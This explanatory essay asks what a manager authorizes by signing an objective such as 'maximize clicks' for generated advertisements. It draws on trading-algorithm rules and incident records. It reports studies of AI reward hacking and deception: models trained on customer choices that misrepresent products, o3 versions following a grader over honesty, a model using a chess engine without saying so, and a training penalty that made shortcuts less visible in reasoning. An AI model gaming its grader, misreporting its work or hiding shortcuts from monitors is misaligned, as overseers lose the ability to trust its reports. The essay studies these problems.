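With generative AI, lawyers may read even less. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, LinkedIn's AI tool made the final decision on whether each document was relevant, and people checked samples from each category. According to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned this. The plaintiffs did ask for LinkedIn's error estimates, but the judge refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. In *Court Declines to Give Generative AI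 Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), Arnold & Porter welcomed the decision to hold AI review to the same standards of reasonableness and proportionality as older software. But the decision leaves the plaintiffs relying on samples whose results they can't see, and it is hard for them to identify a specific gap in documents they never received.

The parties in another California case, *James v. Cerebras*, agreed to share this information. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) points out that the LinkedIn plaintiffs had asked the court to order nearly the same disclosures. A judge approved the *Cerebras* agreement in July. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties would disclose their instructions to the AI and test a random sample of the documents it excluded, expecting no more than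 3 percent of the excluded documents to be relevant.

That 3 percent may be less strict than it sounds. Suppose an AI tool sorts 200,000 documents, marks 10,000 as relevant and is right about 9,000 of them. If 3 percent of the other 190,000 are also relevant, it has missed 5,700 and found only 61 percent of the relevant documents. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn about this effect in collections where relevant documents are scarce. They recommend that the parties agree before the review on what to measure and, where appropriate, when to stop. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which makes the tool that LinkedIn used, but this warning does not promote the product.

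The parties sometimes disagree on the confidence level and margin of error. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, according to the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted 98 percent confidence with a margin of two points, and the defendants proposed 95 percent with a margin of five. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' version requires about 3,400 documents and the defendants' fewer than 400.

Courts sometimes let the opposing side check a sample itself. HaystackID's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that in June 2025 a judge allowed Uber to check samples of plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their lawyers' decisions about relevance. Berman and colleagues describe a July 2026 order requiring Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked as irrelevant.

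### The advertisement nobody saw

A sample can justify believing that at most 1 percent of the bank's advertisements are misleading. But the customer who moved her savings had read an advertisement that promised her a permanent 4 percent rate, and the officer had never seen it. Reading 300 other advertisements does not seem to authorize that one, even if the officer expected a few mistakes in the batch.

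A defender of sampling can answer that the officer accepted an error rate rather than merely expecting mistakes. The officer signed a statement that up to 1 percent of the variants might be misleading and that the campaign should go ahead anyway, and so can't complain when some of those errors occur.

This is right about the risk. The officer authorized the release of a batch that might contain up to 100 misleading advertisements, and should answer for that choice. But that doesn't mean the officer authorized the promise of a permanent 4 percent, which he or she would have removed on sight. An accepted error rate covers only the errors that nobody has found yet, so an officer who finds three misleading variants in a sample can't keep them just because 1 percent was allowed. Factories and courts treat known errors the same way. Dodge and Romig's inspector corrects or replaces every defective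 piece found, even in a batch that passes. Under Gilbert's order, a party had to hand over any relevant, non-privileged documents found in its sample, however good its recall was.

The signer must also be someone who can accept the risk. In manufacturing, the buyer who sets the tolerance also receives the defective parts. In a lawsuit, the party that may lose evidence can negotiate the sample or argue about it before a judge, though *Schulte* shows that it may not succeed. The bank's officer, however, would be accepting an error rate on behalf of customers who don't know about it and would lose the money.

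The bank can decide on its own to accept errors that harm only the bank, such as a missing logo. For errors that cost customers money, either the customers or a legislature or regulator with the authority to set a limit for them would have to agree. FINRA's ban on misleading claims, for example, makes no exception for one advertisement in a hundred. A notice that "up to 1 percent of our advertisements may be wrong" would not count as customers' agreement, because they could not tell whether the advertisement they were seeing was one of the wrong ones.

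Alternatively, the bank could take over the customers' risk by promising to honor whatever its advertisements said. The *Cerebras* agreement includes a comparable remedy, under which a party that hands over a privileged document by mistake keeps the privilege. Suppose a misleading advertisement brought in 200 customers with an average of $10,000 each. Paying them 4 percent instead of 1 percent after the first six months would cost the bank an extra $60,000 a year. The bank is entitled to accept that cost, and a sample of the advertisements customers actually saw would help it estimate the total before signing.

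## Approving an optimization objective

The bank's manager could also sign a single instruction, "maximize clicks", without reading any variants. The manager would then be choosing a measure, and the optimizer would spend the budget on whichever variants raised it. The manager would choose clicks because people who click may go on to open an account. But a false promise of a permanent 4 percent rate may attract more clicks than an accurate description.

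Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. When the bank's copywriters wrote only honest advertisements, clicks may have been a fair guide to how well each one presented the account. Once an optimizer selects for clicks among 10,000 variants, some of the highest-scoring variants will misdescribe the account.

AI researchers study a closely related problem called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In the bank's campaign, the check is the click count, and the intent is to attract customers who want the account the bank really offers. The software can violate that intent just by counting clicks and moving money, without intending to deceive anyone or containing any information about interest rates.

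### Seven of the top ten

Suppose the click scores of the accurate variants follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The scores of the 100 misleading variants have the same spread, but their average is two standard deviations higher. If t is a score measured in standard deviations above the accurate average, the expected number of variants that beat it is:

9,900 × Q(t) + 100 × Q(t − 2)

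Here Q(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above t. To find the ten top-scoring variants, set the total to ten, which gives a t of about 3.455. Then:

- accurate variants: 9,900 × 0.000275 ≈ 2.7
- misleading variants: 100 × 0.0728 ≈ 7.3

Roughly one misleading variant in 14 scores high enough to reach the top ten, compared with one accurate variant in 3,600. About seven of the top ten are therefore misleading, although only 1 percent of the batch is.

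The harder the optimizer selects, the worse the result:

| Variants the optimizer keeps | Expected number misleading | Share misleading |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Top 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |
| Top 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Top 10 | 7 | 73% |
| Top one | 0.9 | 90% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed advantage of two standard deviations. With an advantage of one standard deviation, fewer than two of the top ten would be misleading. With no advantage, the optimizer would do no harm, and if customers disliked the misleading variants, it would remove them. A manager who approves the objective without looking at which variants win does not know which of these cases applies to the bank's campaign.

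An optimizer can also raise clicks by choosing who sees an advertisement. Horwitz and Tham reported for Reuters, citing internal Meta documents, that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to their interests. Meta's spokesman said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. If this happened in the bank's campaign, the promise of a permanent 4 percent would be shown mostly to the people most likely to believe it.

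### Training a model to win customers

In the calculation, the optimizer only chooses among finished advertisements. A developer can also train the generator to write text that wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this training affects honesty, using two small open models, Qwen and Llama.

In the sales experiment, a model wrote two pitches for the same product from its Amazon description. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, simulated 20 customers with different life stories, who commented on the pitches and each picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch most customers picked. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou ran similar experiments with candidates' statements for voters and news posts for social media users.

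Another model, GPT-4o, then compared each new message with its source and flagged problems. The table gives the percentage of messages flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Problem and model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
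| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Most rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. The exception was Llama on social media, where its disinformation fell by as much as 29 percent.

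The sales gains also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. That is 56 percent, close to the result with simulated customers.

The link between deception and sales is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3 percent gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved, so false claims do not seem to have won many customers. The training may have made its pitches more specific, giving it more chances to be wrong.

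El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, income and education. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 percent on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. Real customers might also punish false claims more than simulated ones do, since they can look a product up or return it.

If the bank's generator behaved like Llama under the second method, 10,000 variants would contain about 260 misleading ones instead of 228. A compliance officer reading a sample of 300 probably wouldn't notice the difference. The optimizer would then choose from that batch.

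### Meta's click-trained text model

Meta's Text Generation tool takes an advertiser's own text and suggests other versions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built a version of the tool called AdLlama by training a model on real clicks.

AdLlama's developers started with pairs of past advertisements that had the same picture, title and targeting but different text. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as the better one. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores advertising text, and then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well.

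For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate good advertisements. Together they created about 640,000 variations. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 percent of views to 3.3 percent. The standard error implies a 95 percent range from roughly 1 to 13 percent, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked its suggestions.

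The main results don't measure whether the text was accurate, whether people who clicked felt misled, or whether they bought anything. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are rarer and so give noisier data. They also list factors the model does not account for, including creativity, instructions about tone, and the variety of advertisements on the platform. The trial therefore shows that training on clicks produces more clicks, but it can neither confirm nor rule out the pattern that El and Zou found.

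AdLlama's advertisers had to select each variation before it could run, up to five per advertisement, and they could edit the text first. The bank's manager gives up this safeguard by signing only an objective.

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz encountered a less careful arrangement the following year, when he placed advertisements for a fake cryptocurrency business to test Meta's defenses against fraud. He recounts the test in Nation.Africa's *How Meta’s 'Trusted Experts' helped me run scam ads on Facebook*. Horwitz limited the wording, which lawyers had cleared, to asking viewers whether they wanted a weekly return of 10 percent.

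Meta's Advantage+ then suggested ten AI-made alternatives. One read, "start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz had asked a question, and the software had turned it into a claim about a system that did not exist. Meta suggested that he authorize all ten so it could test them and move his money to the best performers. He declined, partly because some of the claims broke Reuters' rule against false statements.

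This is one reporter's experience with an ad designed to look like a scam, so it is weak evidence of how often Meta's tools add false claims to honest ads. But if he had accepted the suggestion, he would have approved an objective and ten texts at once, and clicks would have determined which text most people saw.

### Models that learn to please the grader

AI developers approve an objective whenever they train a model by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually automated, scores the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

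A model trained this way may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that learned either one behaves the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

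The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More training therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

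Across 14 coding tests where the conflicts were over harmless matters, such as whether to use double quotation marks, later versions again followed the grader over users or developers more often. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers instead, the results changed comparatively little during training.

In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied an open model deliberately trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

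These versions of o3 had not gone through the safety training developers normally add, so the rates do not describe a released product. But they do show that good scores are weak evidence that a model has learned the intended goal. The bank's manager has a similar problem with a campaign report that shows many clicks, because it does not show whether honest or misleading variants earned them.

### Targets for staff and targets for software

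A defender of the manager could say that managers have always set targets and left the means to staff. A branch manager who wants 500 new accounts this month does not script what each employee says to customers. If an employee then lies to a customer, most people would blame the employee at least as much as the target. Signing "maximize clicks" seems like the same kind of delegation.

But a target is only part of what guides staff. They also observe limits that nobody mentioned. A competent copywriter told to write whatever sells, for example, won't lie about the interest rate. An employee who sees that a customer has misunderstood the rate can also correct the mistake. An optimizer that counts clicks treats a misled customer's click the same as any other.

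Staff don't always respect these norms. Employees at the US bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened many accounts that customers had not requested. So people and software differ in degree, and an aggressive target is dangerous for both. But a dishonest salesperson mostly misleads their own customers, while an optimizer can show the most successful false claim to nearly the whole audience.

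Another objection is that AI models increasingly do follow unstated norms. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a December report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The German news report *Reward-Hacking* (2026) describes a tracker, now published by the security company Gray Swan, of which models are most prone to reward hacking. The bank's generator might therefore refuse to call the rate permanent. But this progress doesn't change an optimizer that only compares click counts, because it has no norms to follow.

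Even a capable model may not assume the same unstated limits as a person. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told that the test would measure its ability to play chess. In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, and did not mention this in its final answers. Most human players would assume that an engine was forbidden. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, since developers train such models to use tools. Five attempts are few, but the result suggests that stating a norm can be enough when the model's only problem is not knowing that it applies.

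### Adding constraints

The bank could write its norms into the objective, such as "maximize clicks, but never mention 4 percent without the six-month condition". Suppose a software check removes 90 of the 100 misleading variants and misses the other ten, regardless of their click scores. By the earlier calculation, only about one of the top ten would then be misleading, down from seven, but there would still be about a 30 percent chance that the single highest scorer was misleading.

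The check is also more likely to miss kinds of error that its designers did not anticipate. A variant could mention six months and still imply that the rate lasts longer, for instance with "4 percent, and your first six months are guaranteed". Efroni designed a benchmark partly to study this problem. Its coding tasks contain planted loopholes, so software can reliably detect when a model uses one. The researchers vary how much warning the model gets and test whether a warning also prevents exploits it does not describe. The bank could likewise plant a few tempting but misleading variants in a test batch to see whether its check stops them.

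A constraint also has to apply in every part of the system. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, November 2026) describes a case in which Meta's tools took discount offers from a shop's website and put them in its advertisements. The shop had turned promotions off in the original advertisement, but Meta could still add them to a copy. A separate setting in Commerce Manager, another Meta tool, controlled whether other campaigns could use the offers. An advertiser could therefore have set the right constraint and still published a discount that none of its staff had approved for the advertisement. Trading firms rely more on limits that the system itself enforces.

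### Penalizing complaints

The bank could subtract points for complaints instead of anticipating each kind of error. Customers may notice problems that nobody at the bank foresaw. If the penalty cut the misleading variants' average advantage from two standard deviations to one, fewer than two of the top ten would be misleading.

Complaints would come too late to correct the optimizer, because customers who believe that the 4 percent rate is permanent have no reason to complain until it falls, six months after they open an account. A four-week campaign would be over by then, and the optimizer would have spent the money with almost no complaints to subtract. The bank would do better to ask some new customers, soon after they sign up, what rate they expect to be earning in a year. It could then count only accounts whose owners gave the right answer. That measure is slower and costs more than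 counting clicks, but a false promise would lower it instead of raising it.

A penalty can also discourage a behavior without preventing it. According to Horwitz and Tham, the documents showed that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher rates to discourage them. An advertiser whose false claims earn more than the surcharge still has a reason to pay it. Similarly, if the bank's penalty is too small, the optimizer will select variants that cause some complaints if they get enough clicks.

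The most worrying possibility is that a penalty reduces the signs of a problem but not the problem itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in that reasoning, but features of the answers associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

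If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the written reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Anyone who judged the first run by how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

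The bank could make the same mistake by training the generator to avoid complaints. The generator might drop the word "permanent", because a customer could quote it in a letter, and leave out the six-month condition instead. The customer would be just as wrong about the rate but would have less to cite in a complaint.

### Optimizing less

The bank could also tell the optimizer to spread the budget evenly over the 1,000 best variants instead of concentrating it on the ten best. This would cut the share of views going to misleading advertisements from 73 percent to 7.5 percent, but the bank would get fewer clicks. In the example, the top ten variants score an average of 3.9 standard deviations above the typical accurate variant, compared with 1.8 for the top 1,000. Some of the lost clicks, however, would have come from people the bank had misled.

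Developers use a similar brake in training. AdLlama's training maximized the following quantity:

reward − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

The first penalty grows as the model's word choices move away from the original model's, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. Jiang and colleagues added the second penalty because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. This small case of Goodhart's law was easy to fix because anyone can see that a text is too long, but a false claim about a savings account is harder to notice.

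Neither limit on optimization distinguishes honest improvements from dishonest ones. Staying close to the original model also helps only if that model was accurate. Spreading the budget over the whole batch would reduce the misleading share of views only to 1 percent, the rate at which the generator produces misleading variants.

Reading the winners is more precise. To find ten accurate variants at the top of the ranking, the compliance officer would have to read about 24 and reject 14. At a minute each, this would take less than half an hour, compared with 167 hours for the full batch. A reward model like AdLlama's can score text before anyone has seen it, so the officer could do this before the launch. The optimizer would then have to use only the ten approved variants, and the officer would have to read any that it added later.

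### What the signature covers

Approving "maximize clicks" authorizes the optimizer to spend the budget on whichever permitted variants get the most clicks, but it does not permit any additional variants. If the officer has read and approved all 120 versions from a small template, the manager who signs the objective has authorized whichever of them wins, even one the manager finds dull. If nobody has read the batch, the same signature authorizes the method of choosing but not a false promise that the method happens to select.

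The signature also doesn't establish who may see an approved advertisement. An optimizer that gets more clicks by showing existing customers a rate meant for new customers has gone beyond what the manager permitted, even if every word in the advertisement is accurate.

The answer changes if the manager signs the same objective again after a report shows that the most successful variants left out the six-month condition. The manager then expects misleading advertisements and is willing to accept them, so it is fair to say he or she authorized them.

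In the future that Zuckerberg described, the business would not approve a set of advertisements for the optimizer to choose from. It would authorize the spending but approve very little of what its customers read.

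## Approving an algorithm within limits: the rules for automated trading

Trading firms have for years approved algorithms instead of individual orders, roughly as Zuckerberg described. They usually have to honor the resulting trades, as *Quoine v B2C2* showed. Regulators accept this but require firms to test each algorithm, set limits on it and be able to stop it.

### From the first test to the annual review

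The EU's main law on trading in financial instruments is a directive called MiFID II. Article 17 (in *Title II Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to keep its systems within suitable limits and prevent erroneous orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements.

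The firm must first test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the exchange's rules and keeps working when markets are under stress. It runs most of these tests on systems separate from the ones it trades with, so a faulty algorithm cannot send a real order.

A person designated by senior management then authorizes the algorithm's deployment. This is the closest equivalent to the bank manager's signature, but it comes before any orders exist. Before deployment, the firm must also limit how many financial instruments the algorithm may trade, how many exchanges it may use, its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. The preamble to RTS 6 calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring when a firm introduces an algorithm.

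Once the algorithm is running, software checks every order before it reaches the exchange. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other checks block unusually large orders or too many messages. A throttle counts how often the algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a preset number of repeats, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

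People also monitor the trading as it happens, and the system must generate alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, although this does not undo trades that have already gone through. RTS 6 calls this ability "kill functionality", and it requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

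Every year, the firm reviews its algorithms and its procedures for approving them. Risk management staff write a validation report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

### A click does not make the trading manual

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention", and some firms have a trader click to release orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the trading is still algorithmic if software determined the timing, price or quantity of an order. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not make the trading algorithmic, provided that no algorithm then shapes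 or executes the order.

By the same reasoning, an employee who presses "publish" on 10,000 generated advertisements has not chosen the wording of any of them.

The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. Much of it concerns two controls, hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit. The trader cannot override it, even with someone else's consent, or get around it by splitting the order. Changing the limit requires a thorough review involving risk management and compliance staff. A soft block, set at a lower threshold, warns the trader, who may override it.

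RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. Risk management must verify it and a designated person must authorize it, so the person who wants the order to go through cannot override the block alone.

### The $444 billion typing error

ESMA's guidance on blocks followed a review of firms' controls prompted by a sudden fall in Nordic share prices on May 2, 2022. That morning, a trader at Citigroup's London business made a typing error. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, describes what happened.

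The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered the amount in the field for the number of units. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings. Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of the basket.

The trader then clicked "OK" to give final confirmation on a second pop-up, which showed the remaining total, about $196 billion. Further automatic checks reduced the total to $189 billion, and an algorithm began selling the shares in small portions that it would have spread over the day. The trader canceled the order 14 minutes after placing it, but the algorithm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

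The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the system had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock but none on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk did have a basket limit. Staff monitoring trading also missed the error. One team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and a team covering for absent colleagues failed to react to 284 other alerts. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

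The trader approved $196 billion of orders with the total on the screen, so the information needed to catch the error was available. ESMA recommends making soft blocks harder to dismiss, for example by requiring the trader to re-enter the order's details. This might have exposed the error, but a hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped it without relying on the trader's attention.

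### The US market access rule

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) focuses on the point where a broker's orders enter the market. It requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset limit on total credit or capital. They must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, and apparent duplicates.

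The rule imposes a general duty to manage the risks of market access, and the SEC has applied that duty to how a firm installs software. Unlike RTS 6, the rule does not set out how to test and authorize each algorithm.

The rule covers orders that people enter by hand as well as those that computers generate, as SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its safeguards. According to the staff, this means the broker can monitor them directly and nobody else can adjust them. A broker may buy the technology from another company, but it may not rely only on the seller's assurances. A narrow exception lets a broker assign some regulatory checks by contract to another broker that knows the final customer better, but the first broker remains responsible.

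The US rule also requires one particular person, the chief executive, to certify every year that the controls comply with it, while RTS 6 requires senior management to approve the validation report.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of a faulty software installation. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings about its conduct.

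Knight's router divided customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. One function for doing this, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's software and did not retest Power Peg.

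In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

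When trading began, orders sent to the eighth server activated Power Peg. Without its count, it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. The router stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. Its trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 percent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

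Senior staff had noticed a large position building up when the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen showed no limits or automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

A limit on each child order would not have been enough, because a program can repeat a small order indefinitely. Suppose a customer wants 10,000 shares and the limit is 500 shares per child order. Twenty child orders complete the purchase, but the twenty-first is the same size and also passes the check. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit both the parent order and each child order, and to check the running total against the parent order. Checking the running total would have stopped Power Peg soon after it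 completed the first customer's order.

Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification in March 2012. Because of a drafting error, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC found the certification defective, but correct wording would not have helped much, because the reviews behind it had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had lost $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

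Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The payment was less than 3 percent of what the error cost the firm.

### When an earlier approval no longer applies

If Knight ever approved Power Peg, it approved a program that stopped when an order was complete. After 2005 the program no longer stopped at that point, and nobody had approved the new version for trading.

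Under RTS 6, a designated person must review any material change before the firm makes it. The firm must record when it made the change, who made it, who approved it and what it involved. ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behavior, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed, trading in a new market and changing the conditions that trigger an emergency stop.

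Small adjustments can also add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the supplier of the bank's text generator adjusts it every week, and each adjustment raises the share of misleading variants by a tenth. The first adjustment raises the share from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, which would almost certainly go unnoticed in a sample of 300. After 12 weeks the share is about 3.1 percent (1.1<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.14), so a batch of 10,000 contains about 314 misleading variants instead of 100. A bank that compares each version only with the previous week's might never see a reason for a new approval. It should compare each version with the last one that someone tested and approved.

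A firm also has to decide what counts as one strategy. ESMA warns that some firms might treat trading in many instruments and markets as a single strategy, while others might claim to have thousands. It expects each strategy to have a defined objective and to be distinguishable and testable. The bank could similarly treat advertisements to new savers and to existing customers as separate campaigns, because only new savers can get the 4 percent rate.

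A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. ESMA expects it to understand the algorithm, have access to its test records, and be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. If the firm cannot meet a technical requirement itself, it can contractually require the supplier to do so, but the firm is still responsible.

### What UK firms do

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money followed RTS 6, which also applies in the UK. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they went out. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Most had a complete list of their algorithms, and many of the lists described what each algorithm was supposed to do and who could operate it.

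Firms started new algorithms with small pilot trades and examined the results closely. Many repeated the full approval process before using a familiar algorithm in a new market. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some checked whether staff had classified material changes as minor.

The FCA also found that some firms lacked a good technical understanding of how their bought-in algorithms had been developed, and that firms using such algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests. Compliance staff at some firms did not understand the limits well enough to question the traders. The review does not give the number of firms with each weakness, but the FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

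### India's registered algorithms

*Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), from India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires brokers to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm for retail investors and its approval for any change. Every order from an algorithm carries a unique identifier from the exchange, and the exchange can use a kill switch to stop one algorithm without stopping the others. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms send orders above a set rate.

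SEBI separates algorithms whose logic users can see and replicate from "black box" algorithms, whose logic they cannot. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again as a new one. The provider acts as the broker's agent, and the broker alone handles investors' complaints.

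The identifier can be used to trace an order to the approval it depended on, but not to tell whether the order was sensible. It is still hard to judge whether the scheme protects investors. SEBI (2025) postponed the scheme's full application to all brokers until April 2026, after brokers and software suppliers asked for more time.

### Limits for the savings account

The bank could adapt most of these controls to its campaign. The table gives an example of each and lists what software would have to check to enforce it.

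| Trading control | Version for the bank | What software must check |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | No variant states a rate other than 4 or 1 percent | A number |
| Block on instruments a trader may not trade | No variant claims that the 4 percent rate is permanent | The meaning of a sentence |
| Maximum order value | No variant that staff have not read gets more than 500 views | A count |
| Limit on the parent order | All such variants together get no more than 20,000 views | A count |
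| Throttle | The campaign pauses after every 100,000 views until a named employee restarts it | A count |
| Kill functionality | One command withdraws every variant, or all those from one version of the generator | A record of each variant's source |
| Review of material changes | Nobody uses an updated generator until someone has tested and approved it | The version, and whether its output has changed |

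The bank could apply the same method to money, with a daily spending limit for each variant and another for the whole campaign.

The limit on each unread variant is useful, but it doesn't cap total views. If all 100 misleading variants reached 500 views each, customers would see misleading advertisements 50,000 times. The generator could also reword one false claim in dozens of ways, and each version would have its own 500-view limit, much as each of Power Peg's child orders could pass a size check. With the total limit, misleading advertisements that nobody had read could get at most 20,000 of a million views, even if every variant in the batch was misleading.

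This protection makes the optimizer less effective. With 20,000 views, it could give 40 variants 500 views each. If 3 percent of views led to a click, each variant would get about 15 clicks, enough to show only roughly which is best. The compliance officer could then read the apparent winners and lift the limit on the accurate ones.

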